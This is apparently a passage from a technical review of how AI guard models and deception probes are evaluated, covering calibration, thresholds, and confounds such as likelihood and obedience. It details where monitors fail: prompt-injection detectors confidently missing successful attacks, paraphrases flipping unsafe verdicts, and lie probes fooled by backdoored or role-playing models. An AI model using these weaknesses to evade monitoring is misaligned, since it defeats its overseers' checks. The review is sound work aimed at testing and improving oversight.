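Naming the attack improved the judge's performance on these data, as it caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. The "security analyst" result is harder to interpret because detection was eight times as high as with the basic instructions, but false alarms were 13 times as high, and the judge flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. It may just have become more likely to answer "unsafe". An evaluator who tested the judge only on attacks would see a large gain in either case.

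A similar trade-off arises when a monitor checks a reply repeatedly as the chatbot writes it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na describes ResponseGuard, which checks the reply after each sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they were complete, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If every check had an independent 2% chance of one, a harmless reply of 15 sentences would have a 26% chance of interruption. A threshold chosen to limit false alarms on single checks will therefore produce a higher false-alarm rate on whole replies.

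### Scores stuck at zero and one

A threshold can only separate texts that have different scores. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful texts and 4% of harmless ones, and 0 to everything else. It makes good decisions, and its AUROC is 0.88 with ties counting half. But a deployer who can accept at most 1% false alarms can't meet that limit with a threshold. If the guard flags only scores above the threshold, any threshold below 1 produces at least 4% false alarms, and a threshold of 1 flags nothing. Randomly keeping a quarter of the flags would meet the limit, but detection would fall to 20%.

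Na found this problem in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Some 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, and at a 1% false-positive budget it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches. Its ordinary decisions were almost as good as those of ResponseGuard, which gives a score without reasoning. On harmful replies, their F1 scores were 76.6 and 77.3. (F1 combines recall with the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.)

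This is probably because the reasoning determines the verdict before the guard writes it, as with other answers that follow written reasoning. Na notes the same kind of loss in *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini et al., 2025), which reports that reasoning improves accuracy in safety and hallucination detection but can reduce recall at strict thresholds.

Na's evidence comes from one reasoning guard, tested by the developer of a competing guard. Rounding may also have contributed, because Na ran the models in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. If the final probabilities were also in bfloat16, any logit margin above about 6.2 would give a probability that rounds to exactly 1. Texts with the same rounded probability could still have different margins, so a threshold on the margin, which Na does not report trying, might recover some of the lost recall.

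### Good decisions, poor calibration

Guards that rank texts well are not necessarily well calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. They measured ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds but, unlike AUROC, depends on how common harmful texts are. The table shows five of the guards:

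| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3 | 35.3 | 19.8% |

Of the 13 guards, Qwen3Guard 8B was best at ranking texts but eighth for calibration, while Llama Guard 3 was ninth for ranking and second for calibration. A bad threshold can give a guard a low F1 even when it ranks texts well. On one dataset of chatbot replies, ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 90.9 but an F1 of only 26.2, because few harmful replies scored above the 0.5 threshold.

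The ECE column averages seven datasets and the other two columns average six. The extra dataset contains only harmless prompts, many of which the stricter guards wrongly flag. Without it, Qwen3Guard 8B still has a higher ECE (12.2%) than LLaDA-Guard (7.7%).

Calibration results for the same guard can differ widely between studies. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5% for the same guard and dataset. The guard's F1 also differed, at 66.1 in the first study and 78.8 in the second. One possible reason is that Lek and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's "strict" mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe. A guard's ECE therefore depends on its settings and on how the evaluator converts its labels, as well as on the guard itself.

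Pham and colleagues also tested guards on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as logs of an AI agent's actions or texts with a custom safety policy. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 2–9% on ordinary prompts and replies, but 39.5–49.2% on the three unfamiliar sets. Its decisions were also poor, with an F1 below 10 on two of those sets, so better calibration alone would not have fixed them.

Their own guard gives clearer evidence that confidence can change separately from decisions. They trained it with and without a term that penalises misplaced confidence:

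| Test set | F1 with the term | F1 without | ECE with the term | ECE without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 66.4 | 66.0 | 7.9% | 26.4% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.8 | 66.8 | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| DynaBench | 74.9 | 74.8 | 5.9% | 25.4% |

The term reduced calibration error by 19 to 28 points and hardly affected F1. When the guard could pass uncertain cases to a human, the version trained with the term decided 73–78% of cases itself, compared with 34–42% for the version trained without it. The version without the term had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, but only because it decided so few. An evaluator who compared only that F1 would prefer the less useful guard.

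### Confident misses

A low ECE can hide missed attacks when attacks are rare. The larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, one of the detectors Biswas tested, had an ECE of 6.2%, normally a good result, on a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. Because attacks make up only 7.2% of the set, a detector that scored every attack zero would still have an ECE of only about 7% if it scored the harmless documents correctly.

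Biswas therefore calculates the error on the attacks alone, taking 1 as the correct probability for each, and gets 90.7%. This is useful for showing that the attacks had low scores, but it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A detector that always reported the base rate, 7.2% here, would be perfectly calibrated but have an error of 92.8% on the attacks. Despite the low scores, the detector still caught 78% of the attacks because its threshold was only 0.004.

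The paper's main result, a "severity" of 0.99 to 1.00 for every detector and attack type, needs similar care. Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 minus the score over the attacks a detector missed. A missed attack has to score below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds of the three main detectors were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity could not have been lower than 0.97 for these detectors. The near-constant value reflects the thresholds more than how the detectors respond to new attacks.

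Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two language models, and about 40% of the attacks worked. The two larger detectors had missed between 53% and 68% of the successful attacks, and the attacks they missed worked about as often as those they caught. A system that treated the low scores as strong evidence of safety would have accepted many successful attacks.

A guard model's verdict can also be unstable even when its confidence is high. *Guarding the Meaning* gives the example of a guard that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The paper tested six guards on paraphrased chatbot replies. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 36–75% of the replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe.

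Those figures probably overstate how fragile the unsafe verdicts are. A verdict counted as changed if even one of several paraphrases changed it, and the same small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. Still, the lopsided result matters for anyone who uses a guard to measure a chatbot's safety, because if a developer changes how the chatbot phrases its replies, some unsafe verdicts may become safe ones without any change in content.

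The user's prompt can have a similar effect. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe reply with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked guard models to judge only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the rate of unsafe verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for two guards that have separate instructions for judging replies.

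### The case for AUROC

AUROC is still a useful measure. It measures something different from the detection rate at a fixed threshold, and is sometimes more useful. A researcher who wants to know whether activations contain any sign of an attack doesn't need to set a limit on false alarms, and neither does a deployer choosing a monitor whose threshold they will refit anyway. A uniform change in a two-way monitor's confidence also doesn't change AUROC, so AUROC avoids one source of spurious gains that affects fixed thresholds.

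AUROC is also less noisy than the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm budget, because it uses every pair of harmful and harmless texts. A 1% budget on 500 harmless prompts allows only five false alarms, so a few unusual prompts can move the threshold a long way. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, monitors with a nominal 1% budget had actual false-alarm rates between 0.4% and 2.0%, so differences in their detection rates partly reflect these unequal false-alarm rates. A partial AUROC, which covers only the low false-alarm rates that matter in deployment, is a compromise between the two measures.

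Rankings can also remain useful when probabilities become less well calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) studied three open guards on 13 datasets. The guards wrongly flagged 6–10% of harmless texts and missed 46–59% of harmful ones. Faulkner and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether each of a guard's decisions was right, and tested them on datasets left out of training. On this new data, calibration could worsen while the predicted probabilities still ranked the decisions usefully. Keeping only the decisions ranked most reliable could reduce the error rate from 31–42% to 15% while retaining 37.5–52.0% of decisions.

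But someone still has to decide where to cut the ranking. The researchers could find the 15% point because they had the correct labels. A company that can't inspect its users' messages would have the same ranking but wouldn't know how many errors lie above any cut-off.

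## Probes that read truth or deception from internal activations

A monitor that reads only text can miss a lie that sounds like an ordinary answer. A probe might still catch it, because it reads the model's activations instead. To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

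Researchers choose the probe's weights w and constant b so that true statements tend to get positive scores and false ones negative scores. The score is the log-odds that a statement is true.

Changing the sampling temperature doesn't affect a probe's score for a given text, because temperature acts on the logits, after the layers the probe reads. But all the scores may rise or fall together in a new setting, which lowers accuracy at a fixed threshold without changing the ranking. A probe may also have learned to track the probability the model assigns to a statement instead of whether the statement is true, and recalibration can't fix that.

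### When all the scores shift

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied whether a model that plays Charles Darwin comes to represent Darwin's mistaken beliefs as true. They trained probes on 1,600 plain statements, then applied them to statements in a chat format. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B. The researchers report that only the offset of the scores had changed. This example, with invented numbers, shows what an offset of −4 would do:

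| Statement | Truth | Score, plain text | Probability | Score, chat format | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 3 | 0.95 | −1 | 0.27 |
| B | true | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| C | true | 1 | 0.73 | −3 | 0.05 |
| D | false | −1 | 0.27 | −5 | 0.007 |
| E | false | −2 | 0.12 | −6 | 0.002 |
| F | false | −3 | 0.05 | −7 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0, the probe classifies all six plain statements correctly. In the chat format it calls all six false, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The AUROC is 1 in both cases, because the order of the scores hasn't changed. An evaluator who tested the probe only on false statements would find nothing wrong.

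The opposite shift would create a spurious gain. A developer who switched from the chat format to plain text would see accuracy double.

Temperature scaling can't correct an offset in a probe's scores, because it never changes a score's sign. Adding 4 to every score would correct an offset of −4, as would moving the threshold from 0 to −4. But a threshold that suits one setting can fail in another, as it did for jailbreak monitors on real user prompts.

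Sturgeon and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling the scores in each setting:

rescaled score = (score − mean for false statements) / (mean for true statements − mean for false statements)

In the example, statement A gets 1.25 in both formats. The formula also corrects for uniform stretching of the scores, but it requires labelled statements in every setting.

For Llama, the probe had a ranking problem as well as an offset. The paper's estimate of the best achievable AUROC is about 0.98. The probe's AUROC was a little lower than that at layer 56 and fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Adding a constant to the probe's scores doesn't change their ranking, so the paper's results from the original probe at layer 30 deserve less weight than those from layer 56.

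Comparing changes in score also removes an offset. Sturgeon and colleagues compared false claims that Darwin's contemporaries believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false claims they would have rejected. On Llama at layer 56, role-play prompts raised the scores of the claims the character would have believed by 0.86 relative to the other group.

A constant shift would cancel out of that difference. But prompting the model to be Darwin probably also makes the aether claim more likely as text, so a probe that tracked likelihood could produce the same result. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

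### Likelihood in place of truth

Developers train models to be honest, so a model usually assigns higher probability to true answers than to false ones. A probe trained on such answers could learn to detect how likely an answer is rather than whether it is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this and related problems.

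The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. They point out that users see the same false claim whether the model is lying or, as some people would say, acting.

Three models answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. One researcher checked the 8,916 responses by hand. The honest answer had the higher likelihood in 83.1% of pairs, averaged over the characters. A detector that always labeled the more likely answer in each pair as honest would therefore be right about five times out of six without any information about truth.

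The researchers then built three test sets in which truth and a possible confounder point in opposite directions:

- **Likelihood:** The model sees 16 rounds of a game that rewards false answers, nearly all of them answered falsely. In the next round it gives the false answer a typical probability of 0.999 and the true one about 0.01.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't require the model to agree. The false answer matches the character's belief.
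- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the wrong answer follows it, "[11]".

The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. The labels describe each probe's training data, and the first two rows are versions of the same earlier probe. "Own prompts" means each answer follows the prompt that produced it, and "shared prompt" means both answers follow the character's prompt.

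| Probe | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
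| "Did you lie?" as a follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the likelihood test, the earlier probes scored between 0.399 and 1.000, and three scored at least 0.98. A probe that measured only likelihood would score close to 0, because the false answer was the likelier one in every pair. Even the lowest score was closer to the chance level expected of a probe with no signal than to 0.

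The likelihood test may also be easier than it looks. Each round's prompt includes a correct "factual assessment" of the question, so a probe could score well by checking whether the answer agrees with it. However, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored only 0.639, so this shortcut doesn't work for at least one probe that might be expected to use it.

The evidence for compliance as a confounder is much stronger. Seven of the nine earlier versions scored 0.17 or less on that test, so they nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. Likelihood could still contribute, since the researchers don't report what probability the model assigned to these answers.

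### Putting both answers after the same prompt

The "own prompts" scores are hard to interpret because the prompt reveals the label. Every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", and every false answer follows a prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". A probe could score 1 just by recognising the prompt.

The shared-prompt test removes this clue. For example, when the question is whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant's true answer and the conspiracy theorist's false one both follow the conspiracy theorist's prompt, and the probe has to tell them apart. The score of the probe trained on honest or dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the follow-up probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

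Under the shared prompt, the false answer is more likely, agrees with the character's beliefs and follows the instruction to play the character. A fall in AUROC could come from any of these changes, or from the probe no longer having the prompt as a clue. The follow-up probe's fall is especially hard to attribute to likelihood, since that probe scored 1.000 on the likelihood test. Across the nine earlier versions, higher scores on the likelihood test did not tend to go with higher scores on the shared-prompt test (rank correlation about −0.2).

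A simpler explanation is that probes may fail on any text a model didn't produce itself, and the model would not normally have written the true answer under the character's prompt. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, so that the false answer was the one out of place. The follow-up probe scored 0.991 and the honest-or-dishonest probe 0.819, so misplaced text alone can't explain their failures. The probe trained on honest or untruthful instructions was an exception, scoring lower under the assistant's prompt (0.602) than under the character's (0.824).

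### Training on disobedient true answers

The new probe uses training data that separates truth from likelihood and obedience. Like the chat-reply probe, it learns from simple statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", and their negations, but it also learns from questions paired with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled deceptive. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the obedient wrong answer, so neither likelihood nor obedience can help the probe identify the true answer.

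On Llama, the new probe scored 0.976 on the shared-prompt test, compared with 0.885 for the chat-reply probe. A version of the new probe trained on the same two topics as the chat-reply probe scored 0.975, so the gain comes from the added type of question, not the extra topics.

But the gain isn't good evidence that likelihood was the problem, because the chat-reply probe had already scored 1.000 on the likelihood test without the new questions. Adding them raised its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. Obedience therefore looks more important than likelihood on Llama, though the experiment can't fully separate their effects because the added examples reverse both together.

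On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe's average shared-prompt score was 0.900, slightly below the 0.934 of the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt. The new probe scored only 0.693 on the wizard character. Scores were lowest on fictional characters for all three models, perhaps because training text describes fictional worlds in such detail that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

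Passing the three confounder tests doesn't guarantee that a probe is sound. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.171 on the shared-prompt test. The character's beliefs might explain the low score, since a conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real might have lied from the character's point of view, and the follow-up question could reveal this. However, the persona-belief test should have detected such a problem, and the probe passed it. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

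A score of 0.171 is still informative, because reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.829. The same reversal would lower the probe's perfect score on the original prompts to 0, so a deployer would need to know in advance when to reverse the sign.

### When the training labels fit two readings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can get a perfect score in training even though it is unclear what the probe detects. In a simple game, the prompt tells a model that an "access flag" is 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases could have learned to detect either one.

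With a rival, the two are opposites. The same probe's AUROCs for truth and for the required answer must therefore add up to 1:

AUROC for required answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the truth. An evaluator who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

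The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its success came from separating the two labels. The probe may also have read a stored copy of the prompt, which states the answer, and the result doesn't show that the model used that information. Jayabahu also found that the model's confidence in its answers did not predict which probes would be inverted, so confidence is a poor explanation for these failures.

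Retraining a probe for each comparison can also distort the scores. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of a system prompt and, for each version, trained a new probe on ally conversations only. The new probes' AUROCs for truth on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on one reference prompt and reused without changes, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 versions. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986 on the same rival conversations, though both were perfect on ally conversations.

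Evaluators who compare a model before and after training can reuse the original probe, which may no longer suit the new activations, or retrain it, in which case it may learn something else. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes for each fine-tuned model. For models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, they also tested the original probe. The scores of false statements shifted at least as much as with the retrained probes, which makes the shift in those models more convincing.

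A probe's scores can also become a worse guide to correctness during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a question was right, then used the same probe, unchanged, when the user asked again. The score rose on 79 of 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. Scores also rose when the model corrected itself, so Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true.

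The likelihood of the model's answers often rose during the same turns. This would fit a probe that partly follows likelihood, but Tran's evidence is only correlational. The finding held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and has some support from Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold on new questions for four other models.

### What a probe adds to confidence

If a probe mostly measures likelihood, an evaluator could get the same information more easily from the model's output probabilities. A fair test of a probe therefore compares it with a detector that uses only confidence. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) provides such a baseline for models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. These models answer yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contains a trigger, such as a woman's name or a morning timestamp, in which case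 they usually answer falsely.

Asad and colleagues averaged the probability of every token in each response and treated low averages as suspicious. In five of six backdoored models, this method separated false answers produced by the trigger from correct ordinary answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, the AUROC was 0.45, no better than chance. That model's average token probability was 0.896 for false answers and 0.890 for correct ones.

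The five good scores would be hard for a probe to beat, but they may overstate how well confidence identifies false answers. All the false answers came from prompts with a trigger, and all the correct ones came from prompts without one. The trigger could have changed the model's confidence whether or not the answer was false. Comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to triggered prompts would help settle this.

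Token confidence was less useful when models deceived someone without being told to give a false answer. On two sets of scenarios, its AUROC was 0.60 and 0.61 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.52 and 0.74 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct worked better, scoring 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would beat token confidence in all four cases, but would beat asking the model in only one.

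Asad and colleagues also compared a probe directly with the model's own opinion. They showed each model a finished response, asked whether it was deceptive, and trained a probe on the activations just before the verdict. A separate AI monitor supplied the labels. They later applied the same probe to activations from when the model was writing the response:

| Detector | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
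| Probe, judging a finished response | 0.943 | 0.960 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.877 | 0.922 |
| Random directions, 95th percentile | 0.757 | 0.841 |
| Shuffled labels, 95th percentile | 0.537 | 0.538 |
| Probe, while the model writes | 0.685 | 0.682 |
| Random directions while it writes, 95th percentile | 0.728 | 0.822 |

The probe improved on the model's own verdict by 0.07 and 0.04, much less than its distance from 0.5. Some random directions in the activations also did surprisingly well, and the probe did no better than the best of them while the model was writing. The probe could help a model judge a finished text, but these results give no reason to think it would detect deception as the model writes.

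Controls such as shuffled labels derive from the "control tasks" that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019 for probes of grammar. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe that predicts these labels well must have memorised them, so its success on a real task is weak evidence about what the model represents. Like the unlearning controls for reasoning steps, a control task measures how much of a result the method can produce by itself.

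A control task can't show whether a probe has learned truth or likelihood. Likelihood is a real property of statements that a probe can learn without memorising anything, so a likelihood probe would fall to chance on shuffled labels just as a truth probe would. Telling them apart requires true statements to which the model assigns low probability and false ones to which it assigns high probability. Von Klinski and colleagues' new training data include both.

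### Is likelihood good enough to catch lies?

Someone who only wants to catch lies might not care whether a probe measures truth or likelihood. The honest answer was the more likely one in 83.1% of von Klinski and colleagues' pairs, and low token confidence identified most of the backdoored models. If lies are usually less likely than honest answers, likelihood is a useful warning sign.

This is a good argument for using likelihood as one signal among several, but a weaker one for trusting a probe that tracks it, because the signal fades as training makes a model's lies more probable. Suppose a company fine-tunes a sales chatbot on old conversations in which staff falsely called a watch waterproof. Before fine-tuning, the chatbot gives that claim a probability of 0.1, and a likelihood-based detector flags it. Afterwards the probability is 0.9, and the detector no longer flags it. The company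 would detect fewer lies even though the chatbot was telling customers more of them.

A detector that relies on likelihood can also flag surprising truths as lies. For example, a model may assign low probability to a correct warning about a rare drug interaction.

The backdoored Qwen2.5-72B is a harder case. It was as confident in its false answers as in its correct ones, and when asked, it rated the false answers as very likely to be true. Asad and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as though it believes them. A detector of deliberate lies might then be right not to flag these answers, though the user would still be misinformed. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the evaluator wants to detect lies or falsehoods.

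If a probe mostly tracks likelihood, it will miss the same lies as a token-confidence check, and a company that combines the two may wrongly think it has two independent safeguards. Researchers could show what the probe adds by measuring how well it separates true from false answers to which the model assigns equal probability, but none of these studies reports that figure.

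## Corrections and controls, and where each one fails

Testing a probe on answers of equal probability holds confidence fixed. Other checks hold fixed the sharpness of the outputs, the order of the cases, the false-alarm rate, or the amount of disturbance. Each check rules out a different explanation for a gain in score. Each can also fail, either by leaving a spurious gain in place or by removing a real one.

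### One temperature for all outputs

To use temperature scaling as a control, the evaluator fits a temperature for each model and recomputes the safety score. This assumes that a single factor describes the error in the model's confidence, and that the same factor applies to the safety-test inputs. The second assumption failed for classifiers that read partly erased inputs. It can also fail when harmless messages dominate the labelled data, because they largely determine the temperature. Biswas found that very low scores for attacks can occur even when the overall ECE is low.

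Even when scaling calibrates two models perfectly, the more accurate one is still more confident, because calibration matches confidence to accuracy. Suppose one guard model is right 95% of the time and another 70%, and after scaling each model's confidence equals its accuracy on every input. If deleting the highlighted words halves the margin in both, the probability falls by 0.14 for the first guard and 0.10 for the second. The more accurate guard therefore gets the higher comprehensiveness score, although the highlighted words account for the same share of the margin in both.

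A better test of whether sharpness produced a gain is to adjust only the old guard's temperature until its average confidence matches the new guard's, then score the same explanations again. If the old guard now gets the same score as the new one, the gain is no longer evidence of better explanations.

Guo and colleagues also describe vector and matrix scaling, which fit many more parameters. Unlike a single temperature, these can change the model's top answer. When they do, the evaluator is no longer testing the decisions the deployed model would make.

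Keeping every decision the same is also a limitation. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another. For two of the models, they saved the logits for "Yes" and "No" and recomputed the confidence at different temperatures. Higher temperatures lowered the calibration error of Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, and had less effect on Qwen2.5-72B. Every answer stayed the same, and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones hardly moved. (With two outcomes it shouldn't move at all, so rounding probably explains the small changes.)

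The models in that study often mistook indirect causes for direct ones. Viral exposure, for example, is an indirect cause of a positive test because it leads to one only through infection. Across all the models, 40.0% of answers about indirect causes called them direct, compared with 28.2% for pairs with no such link. Temperature scaling can make a model less confident in these mistakes but can't correct them, so a lower ECE is not evidence that a model makes better decisions.

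Temperature scaling achieves even less when a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence. Suppose a guard reports 0.999 confidence for every message and is right 85% of the time. A temperature of about 4 lowers every confidence to 0.85 and the ECE to zero, but the guard's wrong answers still have the same confidence as its right ones.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that many models trained to follow instructions put almost all the probability on one of the labels A to D, whether or not it was correct. Training to reason had no consistent effect. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. An evaluator should therefore plot each model's confidence distribution before trying to correct its confidence.

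Müller and colleagues argue that recalibration cannot recover information that the scores no longer contain. This is true if confidence has become unrelated to correctness. But if the scores are equal only because they were rounded, the margins may still differ, and their AUROC would show whether those differences help identify errors.

A single temperature also can't repair the shape of a distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked models for random numbers from specified distributions. They fine-tuned some versions for the task and tried different sampling temperatures on the originals. No original model matched fine-tuning on both the share of valid numbers and closeness to the target distribution at any temperature. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after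 seeing the results, the original beat both fine-tuned versions only for the smallest Qwen model.

When a model that should pick a number from 1 to 10 strongly prefers 7, raising the temperature makes the other numbers more likely, but it also makes words that aren't numbers more likely. Refusal scores have a similar problem when training moves probability from "Sorry" to "I can't", because changing the temperature can't move it back.

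### When temperature changes the ranking

Temperature can't change the AUROC of a two-way "safe" or "unsafe" score, but it can reorder confidence scores computed over more outcomes.

Suppose a model answers two questions. Question A has ten options, one with a logit of 2 and nine with a logit of 0. Question B has two options, with logits of 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Confidence on A | Confidence on B |
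|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.982 |

The model is more confident in its answer to B at the first two temperatures and in its answer to A at the third. If its answer to A is right and its answer to B is wrong, this pair lowers the AUROC at the first two temperatures and raises it at the third, though neither answer has changed.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a general formula that explains the reversal:

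confidence at temperature T = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ rⱼ^(1/T))

Here rⱼ is exp(rival j's logit − the top logit), so it is small for a weak rival. Question A has nine rivals with r = 0.135, and question B has one with r = 0.368. At temperature 1, the r values sum to 1.22 for A and 0.368 for B. Lowering the temperature raises each r to a higher power, which shrinks the small values fastest. At temperature 0.25, the sums are 0.003 for A and 0.018 for B. The sums are equal at a temperature of about 0.46, and B's is larger below that.

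The paper suggests that such reversals affect only a vanishingly small subset of inputs. But its condition describes pairs that are exactly tied at the new temperature, while a pair changes places if it ties at any temperature between the old one and the new one. Both raising and lowering the temperature can cause reversals. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images in which the image with the second-highest confidence moves to first at temperature 0.3 and drops to last at temperature 3.

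Changing the temperature can substantially affect AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) trained ten copies of a small network to sort photographs into ten categories and measured confidence as the gap between the top two probabilities. Raising the temperature from 1 to 30 lowered the average AUROC from 0.841 to 0.784. The networks and their answers were the same at every temperature, so temperature must have caused the fall. However, the study covers only one small architecture, and Cacioli added the temperature test after registering the original plan.

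This can change which training method looks better. Cacioli's networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, had a slightly higher AUROC than similar networks trained with squared error (0.842 against 0.836). Their logits were also about 15 times as large, and dividing them by about 15 lowered the AUROC to 0.789, clearly below that of the squared-error networks. Neither comparison is obviously right, because equal logit size is only one way to match two models. A sensible response is to report both results, as *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) does for its own measure of ranking.

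AUROC can also rise for reasons unrelated to temperature. Tehabsim and colleagues found three badly formatted prompts among the harmful reference prompts of MTK, the jailbreak monitor that compares new prompts with stored ones. On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC for the SAA family of attacks tended to be higher when the reference set contained more of these prompts (rank correlation 0.83 over 50 random draws). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC. They also compared the random seeds in MTK's released settings with 50 runs using other draws. The released seed ranked first by average AUROC for three chatbots and second for the fourth, so results from those seeds alone overstate the method's performance.

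### Thresholds refitted to the target data

A good ranking doesn't guarantee useful alarms, so a comparison of alarms also needs a fixed false-alarm rate. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a version of the usual threshold rule that allows for small samples, in a detector of adversarial images. With n harmless inputs and a false-alarm budget of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score:

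k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

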